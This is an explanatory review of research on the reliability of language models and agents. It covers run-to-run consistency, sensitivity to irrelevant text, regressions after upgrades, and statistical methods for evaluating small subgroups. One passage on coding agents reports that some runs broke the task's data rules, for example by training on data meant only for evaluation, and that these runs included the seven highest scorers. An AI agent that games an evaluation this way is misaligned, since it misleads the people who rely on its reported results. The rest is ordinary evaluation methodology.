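Repeated success and outcome consistency can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model raises the chance of success on a hard question from 0 to 0.6. The chance of five successes in a row rises from 0 to 0.08, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.04, because the old model always failed and the new one sometimes succeeds. A model can therefore become more useful while becoming less consistent, so whether its reliability has improved can depend on the measure used.

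### Irrelevant text before the question

A coding agent may read thousands of words of mostly irrelevant logs and source files before it makes a small edit. To test whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) put nonsense in front of benchmark questions. Each of the ten nonsense passages contained about 21,000 characters of random letter strings, excluding common English words.

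They tested eight language models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice with each of the ten passages. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as the model allowed.

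For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. Then:

average change = average of Δᵢ

instability = average of |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one of ten questions, rises from 40% to 90% on another, and stays the same on the other eight. The average change is 0, the instability is 10 points, and the worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

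Chance alone makes both instability and worst-tail degradation positive. If a model's true success rate on a question is 50% with or without the nonsense, the difference between two sets of 20 trials has a standard error of about 16 points. Selecting the worst tenth of questions then picks out those with the unluckiest trials. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which the nonsense did nothing, drawing both sets of trials at random from the runs without it. They then subtracted each measure's average simulated value from its measured value. This correction reduces GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 points to 10.0.

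The corrected results for MMLU-Pro are:

| | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

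GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its score fell by about 20 points on the tenth of questions where it lost the most. That loss alone would lower the average by about 2 points, so gains on other questions must have offset it. Across the four benchmarks, the average moved by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Larger changes included a fall of 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA and a rise of 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA-Diamond.

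The largest worst-tail loss was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers used 190 questions from that benchmark, so the worst tenth is only 19 questions. As a second check, they selected the worst tenth using half the trials and measured the loss on the other half. The result was 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but chance can't explain it.

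The questions that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noise can produce a low correlation, so the researchers also split each model's trials into two halves and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. The average was 0.73, so each model's changes are largely repeatable, but other models don't share them. A second model may therefore be a useful check on this kind of error, because it is unlikely to go wrong on the same questions.

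Developers would find it hard to predict which questions will change. Ambiguous wording made no difference. Questions that a model got right only some of the time without the nonsense were somewhat more likely to change (a rank correlation of 0.21), but about as likely to improve as to get worse. Even ten tokens (short words or pieces of words) of nonsense had a measurable effect, but for GPT-5.4 the questions that changed after ten tokens were almost unrelated to those that changed after 10,000. GPT-5.4 was similarly unstable when the researchers replaced the nonsense with real web pages, random tokens or earlier questions and answers, and the affected questions partly overlapped.

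The researchers used a language model to compare GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers to the questions where its results changed most. About 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation slips, while 96% of those on SimpleQA were wrong facts. Reasoning step by step can prevent calculation slips, and when the researchers told GPT-4.1 to do so, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A low reasoning setting brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high did not further reduce either model's worst-tail losses. The main results therefore probably overstate the instability of models used with reasoning on.

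### Questions that get worse after an upgrade

Companies that build software on a commercial model have to switch to a newer one when the vendor retires it, and they may assume that if the new model has a higher benchmark score, whatever worked before will still work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this assumption on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all from OpenAI. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times per question, always at the medium reasoning setting. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (instructions with checkable requirements).

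They called a question reliably better or worse if it passed two tests:

- The difference between the two models' 50 trials was statistically significant on Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Because they ran hundreds of these tests, they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the differences it flags.
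- The success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points.

If the number of right answers to a question fell from 45 out of 50 to 30, the question would pass both tests, but it would fail both if the number fell only to 38.

To check the whole procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 outcomes for each question, assigned them at random to the "old" and "new" model, and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times and report no false changes, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for the changes they found.

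| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made performance reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. On IFBench, the average rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. A company whose product depends on instructions like those 25 would have been better off with GPT-5.4.

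Some of the losses depend on how strictly the user treats formatting. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict rules, but only 0.04 points below it under looser rules that forgive small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the decline, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

A company that ran each question once would have missed most of the reliable changes between models. Xu and Wu picked one trial per question at random from each model and compared the results with the full 50 trials. The full trials showed 457 reliable changes across the two upgrades in the table and the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The single trials changed in the right direction in 207 of these cases, showed no change in 232, and changed in the wrong direction in 18. They also showed 171 apparent changes on questions with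 no reliable difference.

These percentages aren't estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose benchmarks on which the models' results varied. They tried 30 questions from each of 11 candidates and rejected MMLU-Pro because, on 28 of its 30 questions, each of the three models was right either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. A company whose tasks both models almost always get right would probably see fewer changes.

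### One run of a coding agent

Longer tasks give a model more chances to take a different path. A coding agent combines a language model with a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave such agents the same machine-learning task many times. Each agent had to improve working code that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers measured the resulting code's AUROC on a million flights that the agent never saw. AUROC here is the chance that the code rates a late flight as more likely to be late than one that left on time.

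Three agents each ran 52 times with a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and 52 times with a larger one from the same family, GLM-5.3. Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the average AUROC was 0.7380 with the smaller model and 0.7471 with the larger one. The difference of 0.0091 is about seven times its standard error, so the larger model was clearly better on this task.

A single run of each would often have given the opposite answer. The smaller model came out ahead in 28% of all possible pairs of runs, from 15% with one agent to 35% with another. The reason is that the difference between the models was only 0.87 times the standard deviation of a single run. If d is that ratio and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then:

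chance that the worse model wins = Φ(−d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.87 the formula gives 27%, close to the 28% the researchers counted. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power takes about 16/d² runs of each model, or 21. Agents running on the same model differed by less, so telling two of them apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Leaderboards that rank agents on a few runs can't reliably detect differences this small.

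Variation between runs can also help a user who can check the results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that if a team ran the agent three times with the smaller model and kept the run that scored best on a separate set of flights, the median AUROC would rise to 0.7473, almost the same as for a single run with the larger model (0.7482). The team would first have to reject runs that broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Of 312 runs with the smaller model and a DeepSeek model, ten broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

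The study covers only one task, and the larger model's advantage depended on the data. On flights from a later year, the gap between the larger and smaller models shrank to 0.44 standard deviations of a single run. By the same formula, the smaller model would then win about 38% of single comparisons. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of this noise, but not all. The researchers cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of ten runs they used.

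### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton covered a longer period than any of these experiments. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers ask how consistently a system behaves and how badly it fails.

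The Princeton researchers used two benchmarks of agent tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. An earlier team had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton researchers used the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

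Their overall reliability score averages three parts: consistency between runs, robustness to the changes, and predictability, which depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA.

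Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula for outcome consistency counts repeated failure as consistent, so a small model that nearly always fails the hard tasks will look consistent on them. If a model's chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 50% and then to 80%, its outcome consistency goes from 0.36 to 0 and back to 0.36. An improving model can therefore show no gain in consistency even though its chance of five successes in a row has risen from 0.03% to 33%.

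The temperature settings may also have hidden some progress in consistency over time by putting newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which are mostly newer, don't let users change it, so they ran at their default settings.

Five runs per task also give a biased estimate. On average:

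measured outcome consistency = true value + (1 − true value)/5

Model F would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, while model E would still score 1. The formula raises every score below 1 and shrinks the differences between models by a fifth. τ-bench also has few tasks. If scores for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 26 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08. The benchmark can show large changes in consistency but could easily miss a modest improvement from one model to the next.

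Even with these problems, the results are evidence that greater accuracy does not automatically make an agent dependable. The researchers found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. Many models also remained sensitive to harmless rewording, though the newest generally did somewhat better.

### The argument that consistency comes with mastery

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it. In this view, robustness looks poor in the literature because researchers mostly measure it on tasks that are still hard for models.

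The researchers tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They asked each question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of added noise and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

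Robustness rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across the combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, where every model was right 95% to 97% of the time, each model gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. The models were consistent much less often on the harder datasets.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline, model F, which has the same chance of success on every question. At 80% accuracy, it would be right in all 24 versions of only 0.5% of questions, so almost any real model will beat it. A model like E would be right in all 24 versions of 80% of questions. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are easier for a model than others, but not that the model is robust on the hard ones.

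The correlation also comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. It supports the claim that models are steadier on easier tasks, which helps in deciding whether a particular task is safe to hand over. It is weaker evidence about how steadiness on one task changes as new models come out, because the researchers did not track successive models.

Their own results include models that are equally accurate but not equally robust. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were both right about 94% of the time on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and differed in accuracy by only about one point. The larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

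A model can also get a high robustness score because it consistently fails. On FinQA, one of the datasets in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4% of the questions but had the highest robustness score of the 14 models listed, because its answers were consistently wrong. Averages over many datasets can still show a strong link between accuracy and robustness, but users can't tell from a robustness score alone whether a model is dependable.

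The evidence about mastery comes from short tasks without tools, and the researchers did not test closed models themselves. They say their results may not extend to agents. Rabanser and colleagues tested closed models on long tasks with tools, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can answer simple questions about film reviews the same way every time and still handle the same refund request differently on two occasions.

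### What GPT-5.5 adds to the argument

GPT-5.5's results in the irrelevant-text experiment suggest that at least some newer models are steadier. GPT-5.5 was the most stable overall across the four benchmarks among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with reasoning off. Its instability was at most 4.9 points, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 don't show a simple link between accuracy and stability. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 was one point more accurate, but it lost 26.2 points on its worst-hit tenth of questions, compared with 10.0 for GPT-5.5. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 was much more accurate (50% to 31%), but GPT-5.4 lost less on its worst-hit tenth. That may be partly because a model that rarely gets a question right has little accuracy to lose.

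Results from open models suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

| | Accuracy before and after | Worst-tail degradation before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% → 73.8% | 13.7 → 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% → 78.5% | 24.5 → 40.7 |

Both models became more accurate and less stable. The researchers measured these models by the probability they gave to the right option, not by repeated answers. If post-training makes a model more decisive, a change of answer will move that probability further, for example from 95% to 5% instead of from 60% to 40%. Part of the increase in instability may therefore reflect greater decisiveness rather than more frequent changes of answer, but higher accuracy still did not bring greater stability.

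### Success half the time and success four times in five

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

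METR estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. A user who accepts failure half the time could therefore give the agent tasks more than ten times as long as a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time could. The 50% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, so the exact ratio means little.

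The gap shows how much an impressive figure depends on the success rate the user is willing to accept, but not how much the agent varies on a single task. At a length where the curve is at 80%, the agent might behave like model E or like model F, and telling these apart requires repeated runs on each task. One model's horizons also cannot show whether better models vary less. If a later model had a longer 80% horizon, users could rely on it for longer tasks, but it might be just as inconsistent on the tasks it sometimes fails.

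### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can differ in consistency, as E and F do. A company could find out which tasks E fails and send them to a person, but it couldn't do this with F, which fails different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that measuring reliability is redundant because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but say that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that they expect researchers to keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

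The reply is a sound argument for measuring consistency at a given accuracy, and the 22-point gap between OpenAI's two open models supports it. It is less convincing about tasks that models have almost mastered. The film-review results show that a model can be much steadier on an easy task than on a hard one without being perfectly accurate. And an agent that handles refunds correctly 99.9% of the time remains useful for refunds even if researchers create a harder benchmark.

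High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. For a model with average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is the value for a model like F.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

Two models with 99% average accuracy can differ only slightly in how consistently they succeed on repeated runs. At 80%, the chance of five successes in a row can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so users learn a lot from repeated runs. These limits apply only to the same tasks under the same conditions, so a model with 99% accuracy on a benchmark can still do worse when a user rewords the request or adds irrelevant text.

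How consistent a model needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer can review a coding assistant's suggestions and discard the bad ones, while a customer-service agent may issue a refund before anyone checks the decision. They also accept that some users want variety, such as someone looking for new ideas. An unattended agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure. A company could accept that rate if the agent handed a person the tasks it was likely to fail, but this requires a confidence score that is lower for those tasks.

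## How precisely can performance in a subgroup be measured?

Repeated runs reduce the random error on each question, but they can't make up for having too few questions. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 percentage points either way. If an evaluator divides those questions into 20 equal subgroups, each has 50 questions, and the interval around a score of 80% grows to about 11 points either way.

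| Items in the subgroup | 95% interval around a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 250 | ±5.0 |
| 500 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |

To measure all 20 subgroups as precisely as the original average, the evaluator would need 20,000 items, or 1,000 per subgroup. With 50 items in a subgroup and 950 outside it, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall only if the model's true performance is about 17 percentage points worse in the subgroup.

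Combining attributes makes subgroups shrink quickly. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other". According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), the OECD requires at least 30 students from 5 schools before it reports a subgroup's results in PISA, its international survey of student achievement. This rule prevents misleading scores, but it also leaves out the groups that are hardest to learn about in other ways.

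### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval formula assumes that measured accuracy follows a bell curve around the true value, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

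The problem becomes severe as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. With 50 items, the interval contains the true value about 94% of the time if the model's accuracy is 80%, but only 39% of the time if it is 99%. A model with 99% accuracy gets all 50 items right in 61% of tests, and the formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After S right answers to N items, the model's accuracy has this distribution:

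accuracy ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which is about 72% to 99.8% for a model that gets 10 out of 10 items right. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the approach to answers that can earn partial credit, and suggests running more trials until the interval narrows to a width the evaluator chose in advance.

Both recommended intervals treat the items as independent. If a subgroup has ten questions on each of five passages, one difficult passage can lower ten results at once. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for this clustering also gives unreliable intervals in small samples. A Bayesian model that gives each passage its own accuracy can account for the clustering.

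### Twenty tests and one false alarm

An evaluator who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level has 20 chances of a false alarm. If the model does equally well in all of them and the tests are independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 subgroups the evaluator tests each one at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related, but the evaluator misses more real differences. For a subgroup of 50, the smallest shortfall that the test has an 80% chance of detecting rises from about 17 points to more than 23.

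A single joint test can show whether the subgroups differ at all, but not which group has the problem. Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then tested whether race, age and sex helped to explain its results across the 32 groups. These attributes clearly helped to explain accuracy (p < 0.001) but did not detectably help to explain the false negative rate (p = 0.47), the share of returning patients that the model failed to flag. Herlihy and colleagues warn against reading the second result as evidence of equal treatment, because few patients returned and the intervals for most groups were very wide.

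### Partial pooling

A small subgroup's own score is noisy, and the overall score ignores any real difference. Partial pooling combines the two and gives the subgroup's score more weight when it rests on more data. Bi and colleagues describe it as a compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for every group. For a set of subgroup scores, it works like this:

1. Calculate each subgroup's score and its sampling variance, d, which is the square of its standard error.
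2. Estimate σ, the standard deviation of the subgroups' true accuracies. The observed variance of the scores includes chance variation, so the evaluator has to subtract it. If 20 subgroups of 50 have scores with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and chance alone would produce 5.7, then σ is √(7.5² − 5.7²), or about 5 points.
3. Calculate the weight for each subgroup's own score, γ = σ²/(σ² + d).
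4. Combine the scores:

pooled estimate = γ × subgroup score + (1 − γ) × overall score

Suppose a model gets 60% of the 50 items in a subgroup right and 80% overall, and σ is 5 points. The sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4/50 = 0.0048, and σ² is 0.0025. The weight on the subgroup's own score is therefore 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0048), or about 0.34, and the pooled estimate is 0.34 × 60 + 0.66 × 80, or about 73%.

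The same score of 60% leads to very different estimates depending on the number of items and on σ:

| Items | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 78.5% | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| 200 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 61.8% | 60.5% |

Pooling improves the estimates on average. For 20 subgroups of 50 items, with true accuracies around 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points between subgroups, the typical error falls from 5.7 points to about 3.7. The gain is largest when subgroups are small and fairly similar, and estimates for large subgroups hardly change.

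### When pooling hides a weak group

The average improvement comes at the expense of unusual groups. If the model's true accuracy in the subgroup of 50 really is 60%, the pooled estimate will be too high by about 13 points on average. The subgroup's own score would typically be wrong by only 7. If the evaluator knows σ and the overall accuracy, pooling does more harm than good for a particular group when:

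(true accuracy − overall accuracy)² > 2σ² + d

For the subgroup in the example, this means a gap of more than about 10 points, which is twice σ. If true accuracies follow a bell curve, about one group in 20 is that far from the average, and these are the groups an evaluator most wants to find.

Pooling also changes the interval. The subgroup's own 50 items give an interval from 46% to 74%, which excludes the overall score of 80%, but the pooled interval runs from about 65% to 81% and includes it. An evaluator who reports only the pooled result could conclude that the model performs no worse on this subgroup than it does overall. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn in *SureMap* that this kind of estimate tends to understate disparity and can make a model look fairer than it is. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing both estimates with their intervals and collecting more items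 for any group where the two estimates disagree.

The formula also assumes that, before seeing the scores, the evaluator had no reason to expect this group to differ from the others, which is often false. For example, a language with little training text is likely to score below average, so it would be better to pull its estimate towards the scores of similar languages than towards the average for all languages.

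### Borrowing from the right groups

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, applied this idea to models that predict a patient's risk. They fit a second model, called an evaluation model, to learn how the first model's scores depend on a patient's demographic group, health measurements and actual outcome. They then used it to simulate many scores for each group and calculated AUROC or another measure from the simulations. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can thus draw on data about younger Hispanic women and other women over 80.

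Miller and colleagues tested the method on samples of 5,000 from a dataset of 96,229 hospital admissions, comparing the estimates with results from the full data. The improvement over using only each group's own patients was largest in the smallest groups. However, the evaluation model can make estimates worse if it is wrong. In simulations where the effects of race and age depended on each other, a simple evaluation model that left this out gave worse AUROC estimates than the raw data. The researchers therefore check how well the evaluation model predicts held-out scores in each group. If a simple description of the group's own data predicts them better, they revise the model or use the group's own score instead.

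Herlihy and colleagues estimate the performance measure directly, so their method also works for systems that don't produce a risk score, such as speech recognition. They fit a regression with separate terms for each race, age band and sex, and for every combination of these. A penalty pushes terms towards zero unless the data support them. In tests on the diabetes data, the regression's estimates were substantially more accurate than estimates based only on each group's own patients, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. They were also more accurate than model-based metrics, whose intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

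SureMap, a method from Khodak and colleagues, uses a similar structure. For groups defined by sex and age, it treats the error rate as a sum:

group error = general level + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of the combination

If the combinations seem to matter little, the estimate for young women relies mostly on data about all women and all young people. SureMap sets the weight of each part using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error of the final result without setting any data aside. Each person belongs to exactly one combination, though different combinations can share attributes. Khodak and colleagues say the method could be extended to groups that share people, such as all women and women in their forties.

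Khodak and colleagues report that their method, SureMap, helps most when several customers of the same AI model share summary results. In one test, they treated 50 US states and territories as customers of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With a tenth of the data, SureMap halved the average error on a typical state compared with using each group's own results, although it did worse on two of the 50. For a speech recognition model, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on all 20 tasks. These figures don't show how well SureMap works for the rarest groups, because Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, whose true values were too uncertain.

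### Earlier models' results as a guide

Results from earlier models can also help, since hundreds of them may have answered the same benchmark questions. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used such records to estimate the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on 34 types of task. They combined the records with phi-4's results on a random tenth of the 9,324 questions, about 27 per task type, then compared each estimate with phi-4's accuracy on all the questions of that type.

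They used the earlier results in two ways. The first corrects for an unusually easy or hard sample:

corrected score = sample score + λ × (average predictor over all questions − average predictor over sampled questions)

The predictor can be the share of earlier models that answered a question correctly. The number λ sets how much the correction relies on the predictor. If the sampled questions are easier than the task type as a whole, the correction lowers the score. The researchers then pulled each corrected score towards a prediction based on how earlier models did on that task type, instead of towards the average of all 34 task types. The most complex version also shares information among task types from the same benchmark.

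| Estimate | Typical error with one mathematics model's answers as predictor | Typical error with the success rate of earlier models as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sample score alone | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Corrected for the sample | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Also pulled towards a prediction | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Also sharing within benchmarks | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Reducing the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points through more testing alone would have taken about 1.8 times as many questions. Plain partial pooling towards the average barely helped, perhaps because accuracy varied widely between task types. In the weighting formula, wide variation makes σ large, so each score keeps most of its weight. A poor predictor can also increase the error. With λ fixed at 1, using the mathematics model's answers raised the error to 10.6 points, but estimating λ from the data prevented this increase.

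Other Bayesian methods share information at different levels. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools sparse subdomains with others in the same domain, then weights the domains by how the model will be used. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools across items and stops rerunning items on which the model behaves consistently, leaving more runs for the uncertain ones.

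None of this corrects for a biased sample. Companies often review the conversations that users complain about, so the model appears to perform worse in the reviewed sample than it does in normal use. Kawano and colleagues used real user ratings to simulate a milder version of this bias, making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. As the sample grew, the 95% intervals narrowed but the bias persisted, and the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

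### Searching for subgroups nobody has named

All these estimators need a list of subgroups, but the data did not label the patients without chest drains in the X-ray study or the clusters of anatomy questions. If the data include the relevant attributes but nobody knows which combination matters, a computer can search for it.

Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, do this with a decision tree. The algorithm tries every attribute and every cut-off, such as patients up to 65 and patients over 65. For each possible split, it calculates:

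split score = (performance on one side − performance on the other)² / variance of that difference

Suppose a model is 85% accurate on 600 younger patients and 70% accurate on 400 older ones. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the split score is about 30. Suppose also that splitting the same patients by sex gives 80% and 78% on 500 patients each, for a score of only about 0.6. The algorithm therefore splits by age, then repeats the search within each age group. It may find that the lower accuracy affects older patients with low blood pressure.

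A tree that keeps growing will eventually split on noise. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty for each split and remove branches whose split scores don't outweigh the penalty. They choose the final tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly builds trees on part of the data and checks them on the rest.

### Why a discovered subgroup looks worse than it is

Even a well-pruned tree gives biased scores if the evaluator uses the same data to find the subgroups and to measure performance in them. This is the optimizer's curse again. The search favours groups where the model scored worse by chance, and that chance effect won't carry over to new data.

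When the model that is 80% accurate everywhere is tested on 20 subgroups of 50 items, its lowest-scoring subgroup will score about 69% on average. If true accuracy instead varies across subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest score will average about 66%, while the model's true accuracy in that subgroup will average about 74%. The subgroup is weak, but chance accounts for more than half of its apparent shortfall. Searching hundreds of possible splits usually increases the exaggeration.

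Partial pooling makes the same correction. The weight for these subgroups is 0.44, so partial pooling moves a score of 66% to about 74%. The correction works only if the estimate of σ is right and the true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. Measuring the subgroups on fresh data requires neither assumption. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson recommend finding the subgroups with one part of the data and measuring them with the other. Splitting the data makes the measurement less precise. If half of a 50-item subgroup is used for the search, the interval around a score of 80% widens from 11 to about 16 points either way.

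### A search among heart-attack patients

In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (August 2026), Neher and Wolfson applied a tree search to six models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of a heart attack. They used records of 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial from the early 1990s. They fitted the models on 20% of the patients, searched for subgroups in another 60%, and kept the last 20% for checking.

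The unfairness tree method looks for groups where the predicted risks are too high or too low. For each attribute, such as age, it sorts the patients and keeps running totals of their share of all deaths and their share of all predicted risk. If patients under 65 account for 30% of the deaths but 40% of the predicted risk, the gap is 10 points. The algorithm finds the largest gap for each attribute. It then shuffles the patients' outcomes and predictions together 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. It splits the patients only if the real gap is significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes.

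Neher and Wolfson also had to allow for treatment. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, some will survive, and the model's predictions will look too high even if they were right. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened if every patient had received the same clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase.

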